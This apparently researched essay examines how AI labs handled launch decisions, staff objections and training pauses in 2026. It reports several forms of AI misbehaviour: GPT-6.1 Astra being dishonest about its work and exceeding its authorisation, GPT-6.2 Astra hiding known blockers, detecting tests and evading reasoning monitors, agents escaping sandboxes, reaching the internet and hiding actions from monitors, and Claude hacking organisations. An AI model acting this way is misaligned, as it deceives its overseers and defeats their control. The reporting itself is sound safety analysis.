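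This let most customers use the model for writing, research and ordinary programming while OpenAI learned how well its safeguards worked. The arrangement hindered mainly security professionals. A company that has found a flaw in its own system may need a working exploit to show that the flaw is serious. If it isn't in the first group, it has to wait, use a weaker model or write the exploit by hand.

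Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year and later reserved the less restricted Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. The drawbacks include Fable's lower coding score and the vetting itself, which takes time and favours large, established organisations over lone researchers.

Restrictions can also last longer than customers expect. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, Astra's successor, in November, it tightened access to the version with fewer cybersecurity refusals. At launch, only a separately approved group called Daybreak Red was to receive that version.

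### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The Wall Street Journal first reported the decision, in an article that Mint republished as *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The new model wrote better than its predecessors and could complete more difficult tasks from start to finish without help.

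But researchers raised concerns during internal testing. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in that it wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also exceeded its authorisation more often, by continuing with a task without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness". A lazy model gives up when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but its persistence could also lead it to bypass obstacles that people had put there on purpose.

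Suppose 100 office tasks run into an obstacle such as a locked file. In 80 of them the user would be happy for the model to find another way, and in 20 the user would object. A model that always stops abandons 80 tasks unnecessarily, while one that always continues finishes those 80 but oversteps in the other 20. If one overstep does more than four times as much harm as one abandoned task, the model that always stops is better. A model could also ask every time, but it would interrupt users 100 times.

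An overstep does less harm when the model is honest about it, because a user who learns at once that the model opened a locked file can often repair the damage. The user can't do that if the model conceals what it did. GPT-6.1 Astra's two faults were therefore worse together than either would have been alone.

Restricting the model to trusted customers would have done little about this, because it could overstep even when its user was honest. OpenAI could have removed its access to outside tools, but customers would then have had much less reason to buy it. Better instructions might not have helped either, since they had barely changed GPT-6 Astra's overall rate of bad outcomes in OpenAI's workplace tests.

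CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". OpenAI didn't say what score would have met it. The comparison with GPT-6 Astra made the standard fairly strict, because a model could be less safe than Astra but still safer than GPT-5.6 Sol, which many customers had been using that summer.

### A cancellation that worked like a delay

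Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, described the decision as a cancellation, while NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both words fit, because OpenAI abandoned that version but released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. OpenAI later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet the company's standards.

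The decision had a commercial cost. OpenAI announced the decision the day before its annual developer conference, where it had launched models before and where it competes with Anthropic for programmers' business. But customers still had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI went on selling other models. In October it released GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that was also at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026), OpenAI said that at medium effort Terra matched GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional tasks at a tenth of the price per token. OpenAI also said that Terra stayed within scope and disclosed its limitations more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra.

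The decision also helped OpenAI's reputation somewhat. Altman had recently endorsed calls for a slowdown, the company had just paused training of its most capable models, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. These circumstances made the decision easier that week than it would have been a year earlier. They don't show that the safety concerns were a pretext, and missing the conference would have been a lot to give up for good publicity.

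### Whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the same bar

OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra make its next decision harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's summary of its tests, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, especially those of longer tasks. But it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers these omissions in a section titled "Blocker Deception".

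This resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to stop the previous version. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been much worse, or its honesty may have been acceptable by itself but not combined with its tendency to exceed its authority. OpenAI may also have relaxed its standard after seven weeks without a new flagship. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so there was competitive pressure, but the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

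The tests had also become less trustworthy. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. thezvi argued that similar scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. That is plausible, though the scores alone can't show how much ground it is losing. Less trustworthy tests make observations from real use more important, including reports from staff who feel that something is off.

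OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing these results, as it had promised to do in 2025. It also expanded its monitoring for unauthorised behaviour.

### A better process or a clearer failure?

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI measured | Skills, misuse and users' reactions, but not flattery | Dangerous abilities, deception, unauthorised actions | Task completion, deception, staying in scope | Dangerous abilities, deception, awareness of tests |
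| What could block the launch | Mainly tests for misuse | Inadequate safeguards for a Critical model | A "bar" for safety and alignment | Inadequate safeguards, or the same "bar" |
| Who objected | The Model Behavior team | Nobody named | Internal researchers | Nobody named |
| Who decided | "We" at OpenAI | Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee | OpenAI, with Jain explaining the decision | Under the framework, the chief executive or his designee |
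| What waiting cost, or would have cost | Little, since OpenAI had announced no date | Later access to a stronger model for all customers | An October launch and a showpiece for the conference | More weeks without a new flagship |
| Result | Released, then withdrawn | Released with restrictions | Cancelled | Released with restrictions |

At least one part of OpenAI's process improved. In May 2025 the company wrote that it used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress, not to block launches. Less than 17 months later, it stopped a flagship model weeks before its planned release, partly because of deception. The staff who objected also had measurements to support them, which Model Behavior had lacked.

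But GPT-6.1 Astra was an easier case than the one in 2025. Both the test results and the researchers' judgment indicated that it had become worse, and incidents that summer had shown what agents could do when they exceeded their instructions. In 2025 the test results looked good and only people's impressions suggested a problem. OpenAI promised to stop a launch in that situation too, but the GPT-6.1 decision doesn't show whether it would.

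If OpenAI withheld a model with excellent scores because its testers disliked it, the public might never find out. The company could more easily show whether it applied the same standard in September and November by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on deception and scope next to those of GPT-6 and GPT-6.2.

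## How disputes arise and are settled

Most disagreements about a launch end in the team where they start. A tester says that a feature is risky, the product manager changes it or explains why not, and nobody outside the team hears about it. An objector who isn't satisfied can go to people with more authority, but those people have less time for the details, and the objector takes a greater personal risk by going to them.

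### From the team to the public

| Who hears the objection | What they can do | What the objector can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The working team | Change the feature or run another test | Time and some goodwill |
| A manager | Assign staff or move a date | Good reviews and interesting work |
| An executive | Overrule a product lead or hold back a model | Influence over later launches |
| The board | Overrule the chief executive | The chief executive's trust, perhaps the job |
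| A regulator | Investigate or fine the company | The job, unless the law protects the report |
| The press and public | Embarrass the company, or stop buying from it | The job, future references, sometimes shares |

Before the Hugging Face attack, one warning seems to have reached executives but gone no further. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter to Altman from 20 House Democrats. Citing The New York Times, they wrote that two employees had told executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. This account is third-hand, and the executives may have said more.

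Employees who take a concern to the board bypass the chief executive. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, says the leak was a pretext and that he was fired for taking security concerns to the board. He says he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. OpenAI has denied that his complaint to the board led to his dismissal.

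The law protects employees most when they go to a regulator. California's SB 53 covers staff at frontier developers who manage the most serious risks. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or their own superiors. The act doesn't cover someone who tells a journalist or a nonprofit, or who objects to a chatbot that flatters its users.

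Going public can also cost money. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign a promise never to criticise the company if they wanted to keep shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later spoke about the Bing test in India, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. OpenAI dropped the requirement after his refusal became public.

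### David Robinson's resignation

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years there. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier launches. On 3 October 2026 The Atlantic published his essay, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken".

He mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, he argued that this makes regular failures inevitable and that the failures grow as the models become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face attack and other incidents with agents. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes his complaint that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care.

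He also said that, as far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of making aeroplanes fly safely or keeping nuclear reactors from melting down. thezvi quotes him as saying that AI companies should rely more on safety expertise from other fields, and that before they build much more capable systems, they need new science to ensure those systems behave safely when nobody is watching.

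In a radio interview published by WBOI as *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson illustrated the first change with an airport mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box. The flight is still safe because other checks catch the mistake. He thinks AI labs lack this redundancy and that governments could require it.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company was making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage, and that it paused training or held models back when it needed to slow down. He also listed tighter security in testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. These measures partly meet Robinson's request for redundancy. OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra five days before Robinson's essay, which supports Pusateri's claim about holding models back.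 But the reply doesn't address Robinson's point about hiring.

People who had worked with iterative deployment disagreed about it. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, regretted having helped to spread the idea. He accepted that some things can only be learned from real use, but objected to releasing products with flaws the company already knows about, which speeds up shipping but not learning. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon answered that the method had been a great success, because if the models are now too dangerous to scale much further, the company learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage's distinction is more useful to a product manager. Before a release, the team can list what it expects to learn from customers, leaving out faults already in the test report.

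Robinson's critics pointed to his interests, and some people online demanded that anyone who resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose their shareholding. Robinson acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said he alone decided to speak. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's former chief futurist, called Robinson's criticism substantive and remembered him as sober, productive and without fixed opinions about human extinction.

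Robinson's essay describes a culture more than particular decisions, so it does little to show who rejected which safety proposal. Tom's Hardware reports that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change from inside, but that the company's speed made this next to impossible.

### The October 2026 dismissals

Two days before Robinson's essay appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. Jasmine Wang had helped lead its work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni had tested models for misaligned behaviour and was seeking an agreement among companies to keep models' written reasoning readable so people could monitor it.

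All three had raised concerns inside the company about new model designs that might hide more of this reasoning. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed the dispute in an article that appeared in Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Balesni said he had shared a proposal against such designs with colleagues in August and discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. Korbak had argued that METR would get too little access. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing OpenAI's intellectual property.

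On 1 September the news site The Information published an article about Astra's design, and OpenAI began to look for the source. Its security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones, and on some they found disappearing messages exchanged with Ryan Greenblatt on the app Signal. Greenblatt was then chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, and METR had hired him to help with the Hugging Face investigation. About a week later OpenAI called the three into separate meetings, all at 2 p.m., and fired them.

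OpenAI says the researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), it referred to "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that the company hadn't approved the use of Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

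The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak said the company told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which was his job. Balesni said the company no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations" (Koch 2026, *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*). He says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

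OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that she had received the access for recruiting, had asked the company to remove it, and, when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, reported it within minutes. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself wasn't the problem, so it is unclear what the problem was.

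The public evidence doesn't show who is right, and both explanations could be partly true. An employee may handle information carelessly, and a company may be quicker to punish a critic for it. OpenAI also questioned other employees, and if any of them had used Signal in the same way and kept their jobs, that would support the researchers' account. Evidence that OpenAI had previously dismissed people in other departments for the same conduct would support the company's account.

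OpenAI had a real secret to protect. Even Anthropic, which promised METR "employee-like access", tells its staff not to share model architectures. But the researchers have a strong complaint about procedure, regardless of what they did. They say they never received a written explanation of what information they had mishandled. They also wrote that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the METR investigation while the investigation was under way. That explains how honest staff could have misread the rules, though it also means Korbak can't cite a settled rule that allowed what he did.

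thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, accepts that OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons for its silence. He notes, though, that OpenAI would say it supported open discussion whether or not it did, so its assurances carry little weight until it shows staff that criticism is safe. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. He is hardly a neutral witness to that, but people still employed there would find it risky to confirm.

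The three researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and set clear rules for talking to safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. In November it signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, so the dismissals didn't end that work, although the researchers had feared they would. Boise State Public Radio reported that Apollo's assessors have a list of staff they can talk to freely. This rule is clear but narrower than the researchers wanted.

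### Three disputes over ordinary products

AI labs have frameworks and committees for catastrophic dangers, but often not for disputes about a chatbot's accuracy or sexual content. The outcome of those disputes therefore depends more on who is most senior and how much that person wants the product.

Google's release of its chatbot Bard in March 2023 is an early, unusually well-documented example. Bloomberg reported the following month that staff who tested Bard had found that it gave dangerous advice on landing a plane and scuba diving. One employee called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. The argument for launching was competition, because ChatGPT had become very popular and Google had nothing comparable on the market.

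According to Bloomberg's sources, Jen Gennai, who led AI governance at Google, overruled a risk assessment in which members of her team concluded that Bard wasn't ready. Gennai replied that the decision wasn't hers alone. She said she had added risks to the team's list and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who approved a limited, experimental launch with extra protections. Google then opened Bard to the public as an "experiment", with warnings about its mistakes. If Gennai is right, the objection reached the people with authority, but the objectors apparently couldn't tell what she had done with it.

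The dispute at Meta was about minors. In August 2025 Reuters published parts of an internal rulebook that allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rulebook. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, said the examples of such conversations were mistaken and contrary to its policies, and removed them after Reuters asked.

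Messages that New Mexico filed in a lawsuit against Meta show that safety staff had objected to romantic chatbots as early as 2024. One employee wrote that they had pushed for parental controls, but the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. According to a summary of one meeting, Zuckerberg argued for choice and less censorship. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead, and said the documents showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. The safety staff got much of what they had asked for about two years later, after a newspaper investigation and a lawsuit.

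OpenAI planned to add an adult mode to ChatGPT. In October 2025 Altman announced that verified adults would be able to generate erotica from December, as part of a principle of treating "adult users like adults". Objectors worried that the company couldn't reliably keep teenagers out, and that users might become emotionally dependent. OpenAI postponed the feature more than once, and in March 2026 the Financial Times reported that it had shelved the plan indefinitely after concerns from staff and investors.

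The Wall Street Journal reported in February that OpenAI had dismissed a vice president of product policy who had argued against adult mode. The company accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. Her side prevailed two months after she lost her job, but it is unclear how much her objection contributed, because OpenAI was also cutting back on side projects at the time.

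### What departures can show

Resignations are very weak evidence of how often a lab accepts objections from its staff, unless the lab also publishes the objections it accepted, which companies rarely do. Suppose staff raise 100 objections in a year, managers accept 70, and two of the people whose objections were rejected resign and write essays. The public hears about only those two objections, and it would hear the same if managers had accepted only 10.

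Outsiders learn more from the reasons someone gives for resigning than from the resignation itself. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", but he gave no specific reason, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Outsiders therefore can't tell from his departure whether Anthropic made a particular bad decision. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI the same week over advertising in ChatGPT. Tech Brew (2026) reports that OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but that she expected commercial incentives to weaken those promises. Outsiders can check her prediction over time. Jan Leike's complaint about compute was stronger still, because other people confirmed it.

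Several departures from one programme can also suggest a dispute. By May 2024, according to Transformer, eight people known for their concern about safety had recently left OpenAI. Only three of the ten research and policy staff credited on a December 2023 announcement of safety research grants still worked there. But OpenAI had dismissed some of the eight, and not everyone who resigned gave a reason.

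Altman explained the departures by telling The New Yorker that "my vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. A difference in temperament may explain why some people left, but it doesn't explain Leike's complaint about chips. It also fits Robinson's case badly, since he helped write the rules and had no strong prior commitment to the field's more extreme fears. Altman was clear about the limits of dissent when employees raised concerns about OpenAI's Pentagon contracts, telling them they didn't "get to weigh in" on particular military operations.

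People who stay are also a biased sample. They may agree with the company, or they may need the salary, hope to change things from inside, or fear for their shares. A petition reaches more of them than exit interviews do. Before her dismissal, Wang was one of 1,386 people who signed a call for the US government to pace AI development, and she guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier labs. According to the researchers' letter, 394 of the signatories were from OpenAI. These figures show that people who weren't leaving also worried about speed, but not what the other 90% or so thought or whether the signatories objected to any particular launch.

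### A process that people can use

An objection process has to work for an employee who might be wrong and a manager who is in a hurry.

An objection should be short and in writing. A tester might write: "The new version praised bad business plans in 12 of 40 conversations, against 3 for the old one. I object to launching it on Thursday. I would withdraw this if a test on 200 new conversations showed no difference." A manager can answer that with evidence. An objection based only on unease, without measurements, should count too.

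The process should name one person who decides. In the Bard dispute, the reviewers' lead and a group of senior leaders both took part in the decision, and in the GPT-4o case OpenAI still says only that "we" decided. Someone who knows she will be named as the decision-maker has a reason to read the objection properly.

There should be a deadline before the launch for answering an objection. By default, an unanswered objection should go automatically to the next person up, and the launch should wait only if the objection concerns a blocking item. If every unanswered objection held up the launch, any employee could delay any product.

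The person who decides a dispute should record the reason, even in two sentences, so that the lab can later compare rejected objections with what happened. The lab can also publish how many objections it received and accepted without revealing product secrets. Publishing these numbers would do more than public statements to answer people who judge a lab by its resignations.

Protecting employees from retaliation is the hardest part, because a company must still be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets. Before dismissing anyone who has filed an objection in the past year, the company could require someone outside the employee's reporting line, such as a member of the board's safety committee, to review the evidence. It should also give the employee the allegation in writing and a chance to reply. OpenAI could have done this in September without disclosing anything to the public.

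Labs have published parts of their processes for raising concerns. OpenAI released its Raising Concerns Policy in 2024, and its Preparedness Framework lets any employee use that policy to report a possible breach of the framework. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has promised an anonymous route to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a way to reach the board if the complaint is about the officer. Anthropic also committed not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. Microsoft's 2025 framework points staff to its existing reporting channels, where they can stay anonymous, and xAI's mentions protection for employees who report urgent threats to government agencies. Google and Meta forbid retaliation in general codes of conduct that also cover matters such as bribery and harassment.

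SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel for reports of catastrophic danger. Every month, they must update the person who made the report on the status of the investigation and what the company has done in response. These updates come close to setting a deadline, but a company that releases a flagship model every few weeks may release one between updates.

These rules were written mainly for misconduct. An employee might think a legal chatbot should launch a month later even though it has passed every required test. She has no violation to report, so she depends on her manager to pass on her objection.

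## Changing the plan after an incident or warning

A lab may see an objection it rejected, such as the reported warning about monitoring at OpenAI, very differently after something goes wrong. OpenAI twice stopped training runs within ten weeks of the Hugging Face attack.

### From the first alarm to the restart

Suppose an agent in a training run gets onto the internet, which its developers had thought impossible. The engineer on duty stops the run. She shouldn't need anyone's approval, because an unnecessary stop wastes a few hours of chip time, while a late one could let the agent damage someone else's computers. She also saves the latest copy of the model so that training can resume later, and the records of what it did, which are essential for an investigation.

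Someone more senior then decides how much else to stop. If the fault was in one run's settings, the other runs can continue, but if it was in software that they share, they all have it. Nobody will know which on the first night, so it is safer to stop everything that might have the fault and restart each job when someone has cleared it.

The search should also cover past activity, since the same thing may have already happened unnoticed. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 past evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI's review of its models' activity led it to notify more than 100 organisations.

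A lab that pauses training after an incident also has to find people to make the repairs. The engineers who know a training system best are usually the ones who built it, so moving them to repairs slows the next model even after training resumes. Managers should say how long the move will last, because an engineer with a year may redesign a system that they would only patch in two weeks.

The lab should write down its conditions for resuming before repairs begin, while nobody knows how hard they will be to meet. A second team can check a condition such as "Our strongest model fails to get out in 500 attempts, and the monitor catches every attempt", whereas "We are confident in our safeguards" leaves the decision to whoever is in charge that day.

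Any organisation the agent has reached needs to know first. Customers need to know which dates have moved, which products are unaffected and when they will hear more.

### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused deployment-focused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned frontier run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to *Path to Astra*. OpenAI kept selling its existing models and began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after the restart.

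On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and this time paused much more of its other work. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) quotes the company as pausing "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running an existing model, so OpenAI's own researchers also lost the use of their best agents. A second incident so soon suggests that OpenAI had restarted in August before it knew all the ways a model could get around its restrictions.

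The wider pause lasted 11 days. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to results quoted in the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents escaped, moved between systems, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate with one another that OpenAI had meant to block. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October.

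These results are good evidence that the pause was necessary. The pause also helped other companies, because one of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but hadn't released a new version. They released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw.

OpenAI said its tests had found no remaining escape route that was both trivial to use and invisible to its monitors, so an agent might still escape with effort, or escape easily and be seen. That may be an acceptable risk if the monitors work. But on 22 October, METR and Redwood Research said that in a pilot review earlier in the year they had found a flaw that would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI replied that it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards,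 but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

The main drawback OpenAI has named is the competitive disadvantage that Altman and Brockman cited when they called for common standards. Chen said OpenAI had also shifted 5–10% of its compute towards safety. Neither The Straits Times nor The Tribune reports how many people OpenAI moved to the repairs. The most visible change for customers that month was that OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's own behaviour.

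OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed. By then, training had been running for three weeks.

### Anthropic's summer halt and staff moves

Anthropic's first slowdown also followed incidents. According to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it halted external cybersecurity evaluations after finding the three breaches. For several weeks it also paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

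Product engineers mostly build features for customers, so moving them delays features but probably does little to slow the next model. Anthropic's later moves affected the model teams directly. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. On 30 November, it announced that it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the earlier group had moved indefinitely.

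### The six-week delay

In the essay that made this announcement, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had planned to start pre-training its next model in November but would now wait until January. The delay, of six weeks or more, was meant to give staff time to improve the model's alignment and to guard its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, against theft. He said that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

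Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a complete stop. He thinks authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are too large to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed companies could build AI safely. But he also wants development to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up. He admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy: a leading company has more influence on its rivals' safety practices, but being ahead also speeds up the whole field. A delay of six weeks fits this view because it uses up some of Anthropic's lead but not all of it.

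Mathur says Anthropic has used the time to build highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, though that total doesn't show how many were serious. Anthropic is also replacing some outside software with its own, improving its training data and environments, and checking major new training methods for safety before using them.

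Much of Anthropic's other work continues, and its existing models remain on sale. According to a footnote in the essay, smaller-scale research also continues, and Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Anthropic could also use the chips set aside for the run to serve customers.

Anthropic has also held back some models it has already trained. It limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more tests, and it paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. The scope of the pause is unclear. Scripps News describes a current pause on new advanced models, while Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a hold on some newer ones. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay appeared.

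Anthropic will begin training in January only if it is satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The reports on the essay include no test for deciding this. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised in its October roadmap to have a policy framework on the speed of development by mid-January. If the framework includes measurable conditions, the delayed run would be an obvious first case to apply them to.

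### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. Researchers may still use it for safety, alignment and security work once Anthropic has cleared it for internal use. The wait is an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen it. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

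Making capability researchers wait before they can use a new model is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. If a lab finishes a new frontier model every 60 days, a 14-day wait means its capability researchers use the previous model almost a quarter of the time, and a 60-day wait means they are always one model behind.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates what these measures would do to the arrival of much more powerful AI:

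| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improved model | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

By contrast, the six-week delay to pre-training would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, although Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. Amodei's footnote and Lifland's estimate can both be right, because the next Claude model may arrive weeks late while research done in the meantime still speeds up the models after it. The 14-day wait has more effect because it applies to each new frontier model.

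These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants AI companies to pause research and development as soon as possible, so it has a reason to find smaller steps inadequate. It still called the 14-day wait "non-negligible", which makes its low estimate for the training delay more credible.

### Responding to an incident or choosing to wait

| | OpenAI, August | OpenAI, September | Anthropic, summer | Anthropic, from November |
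|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason | The Hugging Face attack | A model reached the internet | Claude had breached three organisations | No specific incident, according to Amodei |
| What stopped | Deployment-focused reinforcement learning and the largest planned run | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | External cybersecurity evaluations and higher-risk training environments | The start of pre-training for the next model |
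| What continued | Sales of existing models | Sales of existing models | Sales and lower-risk training | Sales and smaller-scale research |
| How long | Two weeks for most of it; the largest run restarted on 28 August | 11 days | Several weeks | At least six weeks |

After an incident, the lab has a specific fault to repair. It can test the repair, and outsiders know roughly what it was meant to fix. But the lab doesn't choose when to pause, and each day of the pause delays work already under way, so managers may accept a repair that covers only the last escape. OpenAI's second incident in September shows the danger of this, even though OpenAI may have believed in August that it had done enough.

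A company that delays work by choice can pick a less disruptive time to do it. Anthropic waited before starting a training run, so it didn't have to set aside a half-trained model and could plan which staff to move. It could also work on weaknesses that hadn't yet caused any harm. But the end of the delay isn't tied to a specific repair, so "satisfied with our progress" can be interpreted in almost any way.

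The companies differ less than they appear to. Anthropic's own models had broken into other organisations a few months earlier, and the company was still moving people to security when it planned the delay. Amodei's statement that no particular incident caused the decision can be true even if the summer's incidents made the decision much easier.

Anthropic's delay was nearly four times as long as OpenAI's September pause, but the pause stopped far more of OpenAI's work. Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. METR's review of Anthropic gives some support for this. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, losing six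 weeks of work would be like losing about twelve at the old pace, but Anthropic lost less than that because its research continued.

### What outsiders can verify

The critic Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is ready to start. The best public evidence for the delay also comes from Tech Trenches, which reports that Anthropic had already told investors in its 26 October prospectus that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have serious legal consequences, so Anthropic probably did move a real date. This evidence doesn't show how firm that date was, or whether the run would otherwise have started on time.

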